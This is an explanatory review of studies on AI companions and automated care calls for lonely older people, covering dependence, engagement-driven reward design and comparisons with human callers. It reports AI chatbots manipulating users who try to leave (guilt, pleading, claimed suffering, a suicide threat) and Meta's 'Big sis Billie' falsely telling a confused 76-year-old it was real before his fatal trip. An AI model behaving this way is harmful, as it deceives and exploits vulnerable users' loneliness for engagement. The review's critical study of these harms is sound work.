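In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) found that a single conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not help. The participants were adults in general, not older people specifically. The result also held when the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, so it probably didn't come from asking the same question twice.

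According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the other person in that comparison was a stranger, which is a fairly low standard. A widow who misses her husband might get about as much comfort from a chatbot as from a stranger, and not much from either.

De Freitas and colleagues attributed most of the relief from loneliness to feeling heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot performed. When they followed people for a week, loneliness fell noticeably after the first conversation and soon levelled off.

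Short-lived relief can build a habit without making someone less lonely over months. Suppose a widower's loneliness is 7 out of 10 every evening. Talking to a chatbot lowers it to 5 for an hour, and then it returns to 7. His average loneliness over 16 waking hours falls by 2 ÷ 16, or about 0.13 points. A questionnaire about how often he lacks companionship would be unlikely to detect that change.

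A lonely older man who finds that talking to the chatbot makes him feel better within minutes will probably do it again the next day. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means that people repeat a behaviour because it takes away something unpleasant. This doesn't have to end in dependence, since he might feel well enough afterwards to phone his sister. But if he stops phoning her because the chatbot is easier, he will have fewer ways to cope on an evening when it isn't working.

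### When chance decides who talks to a chatbot

Random assignment can separate a chatbot's effects from people's reasons for using it, which surveys of people who chose to use one can't do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults, with an average age of 34, to two groups. One group chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, for at least ten minutes a day, while the other played word games such as Wordle daily. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends.

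The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 155 people completing it, a simple comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.45, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect like the 0.28 found in Tokyo.

Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether people had formed a habit. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had carried on for at least a few days after the trial, compared with 40 of the word-game players (62%). By the time of the survey, only 6 Replika users were still chatting, while 26 players were still playing.

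This is good evidence that most people don't get hooked on a companion app in three weeks, but weaker evidence about the people most at risk, because participants joined a paid study rather than seeking out a companion. The comparison was also with Wordle, a game that many people play every day for years. Habit is different from emotional dependence, too. One of the 6 Replika users might have been distraught if the app had disappeared, while the 26 Wordle players might not have minded losing their game.

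Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial that measured dependence more directly. In it, 89 people were encouraged to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot every day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. There is also some evidence of benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a companion app designed to support wellbeing improved it among college students, compared with students who did not get the app.

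### The largest trial, and what its participants chose

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble in the rest of someone's life.

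According to the revised version of the paper, the assigned condition made no significant difference to these outcomes. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but either change could have come from the season or a holiday.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four measures by the end of the trial: they were lonelier and more dependent, had more problematic use and spent less time with others. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' scores at the start, which removes some of the difference between lonely and less lonely people, but circumstances can change during a month. If a woman's closest friend moves away in the second week, she may become lonelier and also use ChatGPT more, and the analysis would link the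 two even if ChatGPT had done her no harm. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, was more favourable to voice. It reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, whereas six minutes was typical with the engaging voice. If keener people are more prone to dependence, comparing people who spent the same amount of time will make voice look safer than text even if it makes no difference.

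OpenAI, which employed four of the researchers, wrote that voice use was associated with better wellbeing when it was brief and worse outcomes when people used it for a long time each day. Care calls also use voice, but this finding doesn't show that a council should keep them to five minutes. Participants chose how far to go beyond the minimum, so those who kept it brief may have been the ones who needed it least.

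In an exploratory analysis, older participants ended the trial slightly more dependent than younger ones. The average age was 40, so the analysis mostly compares people in their twenties and thirties with people in middle age. The result is a reason to measure dependence in older people, but it is not evidence that they are especially prone to it.

### Liking it less, missing it more

A British trial gives the clearest evidence that a chatbot's manner can affect attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a sample of 2,028 adults matched to the UK census talked to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, disclosed things about "themselves"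 and expressed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness averaged 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions, and reliance was 2.7 points higher. Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so the warmer manner very probably caused both differences.

People's preference for the warmer versions, however, weakened over time. They found them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at parting rose, especially with the warmer versions. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. They interpret the diverging trends in enjoyment and sadness at parting as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs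 in addiction.

That comparison may be too strong for what the study measured. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations. People can feel sad when something they enjoy ends, such as a holiday, without being dependent on it. The rise on the 100-point scale could reflect mild regret in many participants or serious distress in a few.

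The topic of conversation also affected reliance. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to talk about personal and emotional subjects and others to debate government policy. Reliance was 8.6 points higher in the emotional conversations, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Care calls cover sleep, pain and mood, so they are more like the emotional conversations. However, the reliance score included acting on the AI's advice, and a policy debate gives people little advice to act on, so some of the gap reflects practical usefulness.

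### A year of voluntary use

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Participants in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were surveyed four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Repeated surveys can show whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness, but not whether one caused the other.

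Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using them more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions, although The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reported their study under a headline saying that chatbots will make people lonelier. A single question also gives noisier answers than a full scale, and harm that appears on only one of two measures needs confirming in another study.

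They did track major life events such as a break-up or a move, as The Star also reported. This addresses some of the obvious alternative explanations, but it would not capture slower changes, such as a friendship that fades over several months. For people in their seventies and eighties, failing eyesight or a husband's worsening dementia could also make them lonelier and give them more reason to talk to a machine at home.

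A second year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional characters and invented personalities. It surveyed 439 of them again about a year later; their average age was 29. People who used the site intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and those with heavier use at follow-up had lower wellbeing.

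Early use predicted later wellbeing only indirectly, through use at follow-up, which people reported in the same survey as their wellbeing. Unhappiness may therefore have led people to use Character.AI. About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots altogether, so even people who join a study of the site do not necessarily use it heavily for a year.

Dropout is a further problem, since 63% of the original participants did not return. Most were lost for a mundane reason: roughly 700 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on the website that recruited them. But those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, and had used chatbots less intensively. The study's estimate of harm is therefore too high if the missing heavy users were mostly doing well, and too low if they were mostly doing badly. Zhang and colleagues adjusted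 for dropout using each person's estimated chance of returning, but this helps only as far as the estimate captures the reasons people left.

### Why weak ties point in different directions

An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users seems to contradict the Guangzhou results. Heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing among people with small offline networks, particularly those who wanted companionship, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). In Guangzhou, AI users looked best off among people with weak ties.

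Chen and colleagues compared people who used AI for company with people who didn't, while the American researchers compared heavier users with lighter ones. A little conversation could help an isolated person even if heavy use is associated with feeling worse. The American survey also differed in measuring general wellbeing rather than loneliness alone.

Having few friends probably also means something different at 27 and at 77. A young man with nobody to confide in may have struggled socially for years, and those difficulties could lower his wellbeing whatever he does online. An older man may have had plenty of friends and outlived them, so he may not respond to a chatbot as the younger man does.

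People's reasons for starting to use AI companions also make the effects harder to judge. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which Replika users showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than comparison groups. The same researchers interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Someone who starts using Replika in the month after a funeral may well have written sadder posts than a non-user even without it.

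### Does a machine take the place of people?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether displacement could explain the lower wellbeing of heavy users. They asked people at follow-up how much time they spent with others in person. In standard deviations, one unit more chatbot use went with 0.17 units less time with people, and one unit less time with people went with about 0.14 units lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that could run through displacement:

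0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

That is about one fiftieth of a standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice in their own life. It may still overestimate displacement, because the researchers had not asked about time with people in the first survey. They therefore could not distinguish someone who spent most evenings alone before discovering Character.AI from someone whose evenings with friends it had replaced.

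The other evidence is mixed. Folk and Dunn did not find that chatbot use significantly reduced people's sense of connection. In Guangzhou, a third of AI users had a limited human network, compared with 17% of non-users, but this may be because people with few friends have more reason to try a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users wanted company more than word-game players did after one and two weeks, though not after three. They interpret this as a greater wish to connect with other people, but the statements participants rated, such as wanting "someone to talk to right now", do not specify a human, so some may have been thinking of Replika.

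All these studies examine whether users withdraw from other people, but care calls may instead lead other people to withdraw from users. Two short conversations a week leave an older woman as much time for her friends as before. But her family might visit less, as the nurse Oh Sun-hwa feared with Hyodol dolls, and her council might cut back home visits to pay for the calls. She could lose a good deal of human company without choosing the chatbot over people. To detect this, researchers would have to count the visits and calls she receives from other people, as well as ask her how she feels.

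### What applies to two short calls a week

Most of the evidence on dependence concerns younger people who talk to chatbots for much longer than CareCall's users do. The table compares weekly conversation time, using both CareCall's average call of a minute and a half and Naver's upper figure of five minutes.

| System or study | Age of users | Minutes a week | Who decides when to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
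| CareCall, twice a week | Average 78 in Jeongeup | 3 to 10 | Local staff |
| Kirk and colleagues | Adults matching the UK census | 25 to 50 | Participant, every weekday |
| Fang and colleagues | Average 40 | About 37 | Participant, every day |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Average 34 | At least 66 | Participant, every day |
| ElliQ, active users in New York | Older adults | About 160 | Robot and owner |

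If most people formed no lasting habit after using Replika for an hour a week, ten minutes a week of automated calls seems unlikely to make many people dependent. This reasoning does not apply to ElliQ, because its active users in New York spend more time with it each week than the average participant in Fang's trial spent with ChatGPT in a month.

Proactive contact on a fixed schedule may also carry less risk of dependence than a chatbot people can use whenever they want. The widower with the evening chatbot gets relief each time he reaches for it, which strengthens the habit. A CareCall user gets a call at two o'clock on Tuesday whatever his mood, and can't get another by feeling worse. None of the three trials in the table tested this, because participants started the conversations themselves.

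Weekly contact may be enough for a chatbot to start to seem like a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people chatted with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to resemble their views of the AI companions they already used. All the participants already had an AI companion, though, so they may have carried over their feelings about it to the new chatbot.

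Minutes are also a poor measure of what a call means to someone. The 76-year-old who put off his errands on Tuesday afternoons to be home for CareCall may have come to depend on it, but he might equally have been polite or fond of routine. To tell which, we would need to know how he felt when a Tuesday call didn't come.

The Guangzhou questions were written for apps and would need changing to find this out. With a fixed call, dependence would mainly appear as worry before the call, distress when it doesn't come, or a growing inability to settle without it. A service could ask about these in a few minutes, preferably through a person rather than the system.

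### When the service ends

Most people eventually lose their check-in service. Councils stop paying subscriptions, pilots run out of money, companies close, and people move to another district or into a care home. Participants in the Tokyo trial had robots for four weeks, and the Olympic Area Agency on Aging offered ElliQ free for a year. If regular use creates dependence, the harm may become visible only when people lose the service.

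In Kirk's trial, sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants knew that their daily access was ending. This is only a partial guide to how people react to losing a chatbot, because it measured their sadness in anticipation of the loss. It can't show whether they felt worse a fortnight later or had forgotten about the chatbot. Participants also knew when the study would end, whereas an older person may assume that a council service will continue.

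Losing a doll or robot may be harder than losing a phone service because its absence is visible in the room. A woman who has dressed and tucked in a "grandchild" every night could feel something like bereavement when it is taken away, and someone with dementia may ask day after day where it has gone. A phone service can end almost unnoticed, but its users also lose the social worker who rang or visited when they missed a call, and some may miss that worker more than the chatbot.

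Chen and colleagues recommend that future studies measure distress when access is interrupted, alongside loneliness, relationships with other people and participation in everyday life. The end of the calls in the Seoul trial was an opportunity to do this. Even a follow-up interview a month after the last call could show whether people were relieved, hardly noticed or still missed the calls.

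## What happens when a companion is designed for engagement?

Engagement-driven design means building or tuning a system so that people use it more, and judging its success by how much they use it. Developers can do this by hand, trying two versions and keeping the one that people use for longer. They can also let software learn from each conversation how to increase a number they have chosen, called a reward. The choice of reward can determine whether the software steers a lonely person towards other people or away from them.

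### How software learns which call to make

In *Personalized Digital Care Program Allocation for Older Adults*, Paik (2026) simulated this kind of learning for South Korean care calls. Older people there usually can't choose their call programme because it depends on where they live. Paik tested whether software could match people to programmes that differed in content, frequency, length and type of voice.

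The software used a method called Thompson sampling. For each programme, it keeps a range of plausible rewards for a person with particular characteristics, such as their age, region and health. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw one value at random from each programme's range.
2. Assign the programme with the highest draw.
3. Record the reward that follows.
4. Update the ranges.

A programme with few results has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes the highest, and the software tries it again. As results accumulate, the ranges narrow, and the software settles on the programme with the best record for that kind of person.

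Paik ran the simulation separately with each of three rewards: whether the person completed the call, their score on a two-question depression test, and their rating of their own health. The simulated people differed in how lonely they were, but reducing loneliness was never a reward.

One set of simulations used profiles from about 1,200 users of a real call service. Simulated users completed 44% of calls when programmes were assigned in a fixed order, 60% when everyone got the single best programme, and 82% with Thompson sampling. Average depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 6, were 2.87 with the fixed order and 1.95 with Thompson sampling.

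These results show that the algorithm can learn, but not that it would help real people. Paik simulated the responses using preferences set in advance, such as rural people liking more frequent calls, so the preferences the algorithm found were certain to be there. In the real service, people completed 86% of their calls, which left much less room for improvement than the simulation's starting point of 44%.

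The simulation's design also largely ruled out any conflict between engagement and wellbeing. Paik applied the same preferences to all three outcomes, so a programme that suited someone tended to improve call completion, mood and health together. The model also assumed that each call had no effect on later ones, so it could not represent emotional dependence, which builds up over many calls.

### Two scripts for the same call

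An invented example shows how engagement and wellbeing can conflict. Suppose a service phones lonely widows every day, using one of two scripts. The first prolongs the chat by following every answer with another question. These calls last 9 minutes on average, and the next day the women rate their loneliness 0.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. With the second script, the service chats for a while and then suggests ringing a relative. These calls average 4 minutes, but the women's loneliness ratings fall by 0.6 points because some of them ring a sister or a son.

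If a chatbot is rewarded for minutes of conversation, the script that prolongs the chat scores higher, because its calls last 5 minutes longer than those using the script that suggests ringing a relative. But the second script reduces loneliness by 0.5 points more, so it would score higher if the reward were based on that reduction.

Thompson sampling would find the winner much faster with minutes as the reward. Suppose call lengths have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and changes in loneliness a standard deviation of 2 points. Once the software has used each script n times and recorded exactly these averages, the chance that it picks the winner for the next call is

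Φ(difference ÷ (SD × √(2 ÷ n)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre.

| Reward | Winning script | After 4 calls with each script | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Prolongs the chat | 88% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| Fall in loneliness | Suggests ringing a relative | 64% | 81% | 96% |

Call length is easy to measure because a phone system records it for every call. Measuring loneliness requires asking people about it, and they may get tired of answering. Developers therefore have practical reasons to reward a chatbot for longer calls, even if they don't want to keep older people from their relatives.

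Combining the two measures doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the reward is

minutes + w × fall in loneliness

The script that suggests ringing a relative scores 4 + 0.6w, and the script that prolongs the chat scores 9 + 0.1w, where w is how many minutes of conversation the developers think a one-point drop in loneliness is worth. The software will suggest ringing a relative only if w is more than 10. If the developers set w at 5, it will keep the women talking.

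A reward for completed calls, like one of Paik's, is safer than a reward for minutes, because a 4-minute call counts as much as a 9-minute one. But it might still favour a script that makes people feel guilty about missing a call. ElliQ's algorithm learns from its owner's reactions, so it could have the same problem, depending on which reactions it counts as success.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

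Some companion apps already behave much like the script that prolongs the chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three collections of real users' chatbot conversations, between about 12% and 23% included a farewell. For the test, a language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative.

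The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth, a mental health and wellbeing app called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye.

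The audit can't show why the apps do this. A company may have trained its chatbots to keep people talking, or the underlying language model may have learned the behavior from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might object to a goodbye even if no one intended it to retain users. Still, a company that measures success by use has little reason to remove the behavior, and Flourish shows that a companion app can work without it.

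De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. They randomly gave each person either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, after which the person could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in a scenario about a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

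| Reply to the goodbye | Time in chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
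| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat, but only the hint added more than a minute. An extra 82 seconds a day would come to nearly ten minutes a week, about as much as the highest estimate for two CareCall calls. But each participant got the hint only once, and people might soon learn that the chatbot has nothing important to add.

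De Freitas and colleagues also measured curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment, and tested whether each feeling statistically accounted for the extra use. Curiosity accounted for some of the hint's effect. Anger accounted for extra messages and words but not extra time, perhaps because people wrote a quick complaint and left. Guilt and enjoyment accounted for none of the increases.

A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the hint. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. It worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship.

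The explanations are less certain than the effect. People rated their feelings after chatting, so those who stayed longer may have concluded that they were curious. Guilt may also have a stronger effect on someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for a year.

Some people also stayed in the chat out of politeness. The researchers examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely. Someone who has never hung up on a caller might find it even harder to leave, particularly on the phone, but this is a guess, because the participants were in their forties on average and the study did not focus on older people.

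People who read the grabbing or pleading replies were much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved to be sued. The hint prolonged use the most but had no significant effect on any of these reactions. Customer complaints may therefore push companies away from the crudest tactics, but not from the most effective one.

### Companions that resist a break-up

Some users meet resistance when they try to leave a companion altogether, or just spend time with someone else. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats.

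While one woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with someone else, so its proactive contact competed directly with a human relationship. Another woman had to reassure her companion repeatedly each morning that she loved it. When one participant tried to end her relationship with a chatbot, it wrote that it would kill itself, which frightened her so much that she is now afraid to try another.

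Such scenes can also make money. One participant's companion would act angry and block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning it back and then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning that they exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships, benefiting the product at the user's expense.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these experiences are, and some of the participants were unusually heavy users. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book. Several participants were in relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, whose makers may not have intended them for romance. Some participants also valued their companions, including one man who thought his was worth $40 because it helped his mental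 health.

None of the participants was old, but the urge to look after someone doesn't disappear with age. No published description suggests that Hyodol's "grandchild" doll complains when its owner leaves it alone, but owners might well use it more if it did.

### Meta's follow-up messages

In 2025, Meta tested chatbots that could send people unprompted follow-up messages on Messenger, WhatsApp or Instagram. The chatbots were characters that users had created with Meta's AI Studio software. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* summarises project guidelines that Business Insider had seen. The guidelines said the work would "provide value for users" and help "improve re-engagement and user retention". In a sample message, a film-themed character checks in, asks about new favourite soundtracks and offers suggestions for a movie night.

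Meta confirmed the test and described its limits, according to heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a user starting a conversation, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that period. If the user ignored the follow-up, the chatbot would not send another. A spokesperson said the aim was to let people explore their interests and have more meaningful conversations. More use also brings Meta more advertising revenue.

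These limits prevent pestering, but they make the messages almost the opposite of a care call. CareCall phones people who might never start a conversation themselves, whereas Meta's chatbots would write only to people who had already started one. If someone doesn't answer, CareCall tries again and then reports the missed call to staff, because the person may have fallen. Meta's chatbots would stop after one unanswered message. That is reasonable for a film character, but if an isolated man wrote to it every day until he fell ill, he would get at most one more message, and nobody would check on him.

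The limits also do little to protect someone at risk of dependence. A lonely person who chats every day would easily pass the five-message threshold, and the reported rules set no maximum for people who keep replying.

Meta does not appear to have announced whether it launched or dropped the follow-up messages. In January 2026, it halted access to its AI characters for teenagers (Oreskovic, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, 2026) but not for adults. In August 2026, Meta said in a note added to its original announcement of AI Studio (Meta, 2024) that people could no longer create or edit characters but that existing ones would remain active.

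A month later, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent designed to be more proactive than typical chatbots, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse has its own web browser, so it seems more like an assistant than a companion, but Meta has not given up on proactive contact.

No published experiment seems to have varied how often a companion contacts its users and measured their emotional dependence. Ring and colleagues' pilot measured loneliness instead, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth rather than frequency, and Paik varied the frequency of calls only for simulated people. It is therefore unknown whether a daily message makes people of any age more dependent than a weekly one.

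### A death after a chatbot's invitation

Meta's characters also feature in a case that ended in an older man's death. Horwitz (2025) investigated it for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had had a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. On Facebook Messenger, he talked to "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta itself had created. It flirted with him, told him it was real when he asked, and gave him an address in New York.

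On 25 March 2025, Wongbandue set off in the dark to catch a train there, although his family had tried all day to stop him. He fell near a car park, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later.

Wongbandue sent the first message, a single letter "T" that was apparently a typing error, and the whole transcript runs to about a thousand words, so the case involved neither proactive contact nor long use. The danger came from the chatbot falsely telling a confused man that it was a person. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. His daughter believes he would probably have been deterred if the chatbot had not told him it was real.

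The link with engagement-driven design is indirect. Horwitz saw Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which did not bar them from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet. Current and former employees said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two people said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been unhappy that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta confirmed the document was authentic but declined to comment on the death.

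This is good evidence that commercial priorities influenced the rules, but it doesn't show that Meta trained Big sis Billie to maximise use. Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on Meta's chatbots and fraudulent adverts, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026).

Meta could have written stricter rules. Naver's rules for CareCall forbid the chatbot from even suggesting a walk with the user. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie was still inviting users on dates.

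### Does a service need engagement to help anyone?

One obvious defence of designing for engagement is that a service can't help people who don't use it. Paik similarly argues that completed calls let a service notice health problems in time and help prevent people from dying alone and unnoticed. The people in Jeongeup who never answered got no company from the calls. Trying different times, voices or opening questions to get them to answer would be engagement-driven design in a sense, but it would be hard to object to.

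There is a strong argument for answering a check-in call, but a much weaker one for staying on the line. A welfare office can learn within a minute or two that a woman is up, eating and in no pain. Another eight minutes might also do her good, but the service would need separate evidence of that. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people who stayed longer because of a hint did not look forward to continuing any more than those who got a neutral goodbye.

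How much people use a companion also becomes a worse measure of how much it helps them once it is designed to increase use. When calls haven't been tuned for length, a long one may mean that the person had a lot to say, but when software has chosen a script because it produces long calls, the length may only reflect how many questions the script contains. A company might find that people who talk for longer are happier, then tune its product to lengthen everyone's calls without making anyone happier.

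### Who pays, and for what

How much a company gains from extra use depends on how it earns money. When De Freitas and colleagues studied them, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts, which generally bring in more money the longer people stay. An app that charges for extra messages earns more from longer conversations, including arguments.

A flat monthly subscription weakens a company's incentive to prolong each chat, but not its incentive to make people dependent. Extra conversation brings in no direct revenue and uses computing power the company has to pay for. Meta told Axios that Muse's paid tiers, at $20 and $100 a month, help to cover the computing costs of its heaviest users. A subscription company mainly needs people not to cancel. They may stay because the service is good, but someone who feels unsettled without the app will also keep paying.

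Councils and state agencies buy these services to find emergencies, relieve their staff and reduce loneliness, not to sell adverts. Short calls may be enough for at least the first two aims. But the seller's incentives depend on how these buyers judge the service. New York's headline figures for the ElliQ robot include about 37 interactions a day among active users. Suppose a contract's renewal depended on that figure, and the seller had the robot prompt users ten more times a day. If a user answered four of those extra prompts, even just to say no, the count would rise to 41 and the robot would look more popular.

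The owner would also have less influence over the company than a subscriber. A subscriber who gets tired of an app can cancel, and the company loses money. An older person with a free robot can ignore it, switch it off or send it back, but the agency may already have paid for it.

A public purchaser, unlike a single subscriber, can survey hundreds of users and judge the seller by how lonely the users are. But that would give the seller a reason to improve the survey answers instead of people's lives, especially if it ran the survey itself, as Intuition Robotics largely did with ElliQ's users.

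## Are calls from people more effective?

Most trials of check-in chatbots compare the chatbot with nothing, or with the care people already had. A council that pays volunteers' expenses and is considering an automated service needs a trial that compares automated calls with volunteers' calls. Suppose automated calls lower an older woman's loneliness score by 1 point and a volunteer's calls lower it by 3. A trial of automated calls against no calls would count as a success, but if the council then replaced her volunteer with automated calls, she would end up 2 points lonelier.

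### What briefly trained callers achieved

*Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness* (Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known trial of friendly calls, which were made by students with less than two hours' training. The researchers recruited 240 clients of a Meals on Wheels charity in Texas during the summer of 2020. The participants' average age was 69, and more than half lived alone. Half were randomly assigned to four weeks of calls and half to no calls.

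The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23, and each phoned six to nine people. They learned to listen and to ask about whatever the other person brought up. Everyone they phoned got five calls in the first week and then chose between two and five a week; 58% kept all five. The callers aimed to keep each call under ten minutes, though some ran longer.

On the three-item UCLA scale, average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 with calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 without them. The groups ended 1.1 points apart (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.7), a standardised effect of 0.48. Depression and anxiety also improved. On a second loneliness questionnaire, the De Jong Gierveld scale, the effect was 0.17 and not statistically significant. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that this scale measures thoughts about relationships more than feelings, and that the calls were meant to change feelings. That may be right, but they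 had made both scales main outcomes, so 0.48 is the more favourable of two main results.

The higher estimate for the Texas calls (0.48, against 0.28 in the Tokyo robot trial) doesn't show that people do better than machines, because human operators wrote the robot's replies. The confidence intervals also overlap. Converted to standard deviations, they run from roughly 0.2 to 0.7 for the calls and 0.04 to 0.5 for the robot. The Texas trial also took place during the pandemic, when a friendly call may have meant more than usual.

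Longer programmes may do more. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) describes a 36-week programme in Spain in which nursing students made weekly half-hour calls. The researchers measured loneliness on a ten-item UCLA scale with reversed scoring, so a higher score means less loneliness. Three months after the calls ended, scores had risen by 5.0 points in the group that received calls and 0.7 points in the control group.

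Part of that gap may be regression to the mean, because the group that received calls started out 1.8 points lonelier. Dropout is a bigger worry, because the final sample included only 42 of the 65 people assigned to calls, compared with 43 of the 54 controls. The researchers also excluded people who did not answer their volunteer, so those who found the calls tiresome would tend to be missing from the results.

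### Friendly talk or a skill to practise?

The largest trial of calls to lonely older people compared three kinds of conversation. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being*, report the 12-month results of HEAL-HOA, a trial of 1,151 people in Hong Kong. All were 65 or over, lonely, poor and living alone without internet access. Trained volunteers aged 50 to 70 phoned them for 30 minutes twice a week for four weeks, eight calls in all. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three programmes:

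- **Behavioural activation:** the volunteer helped the person choose activities that mattered to them, set goals and deal with obstacles.
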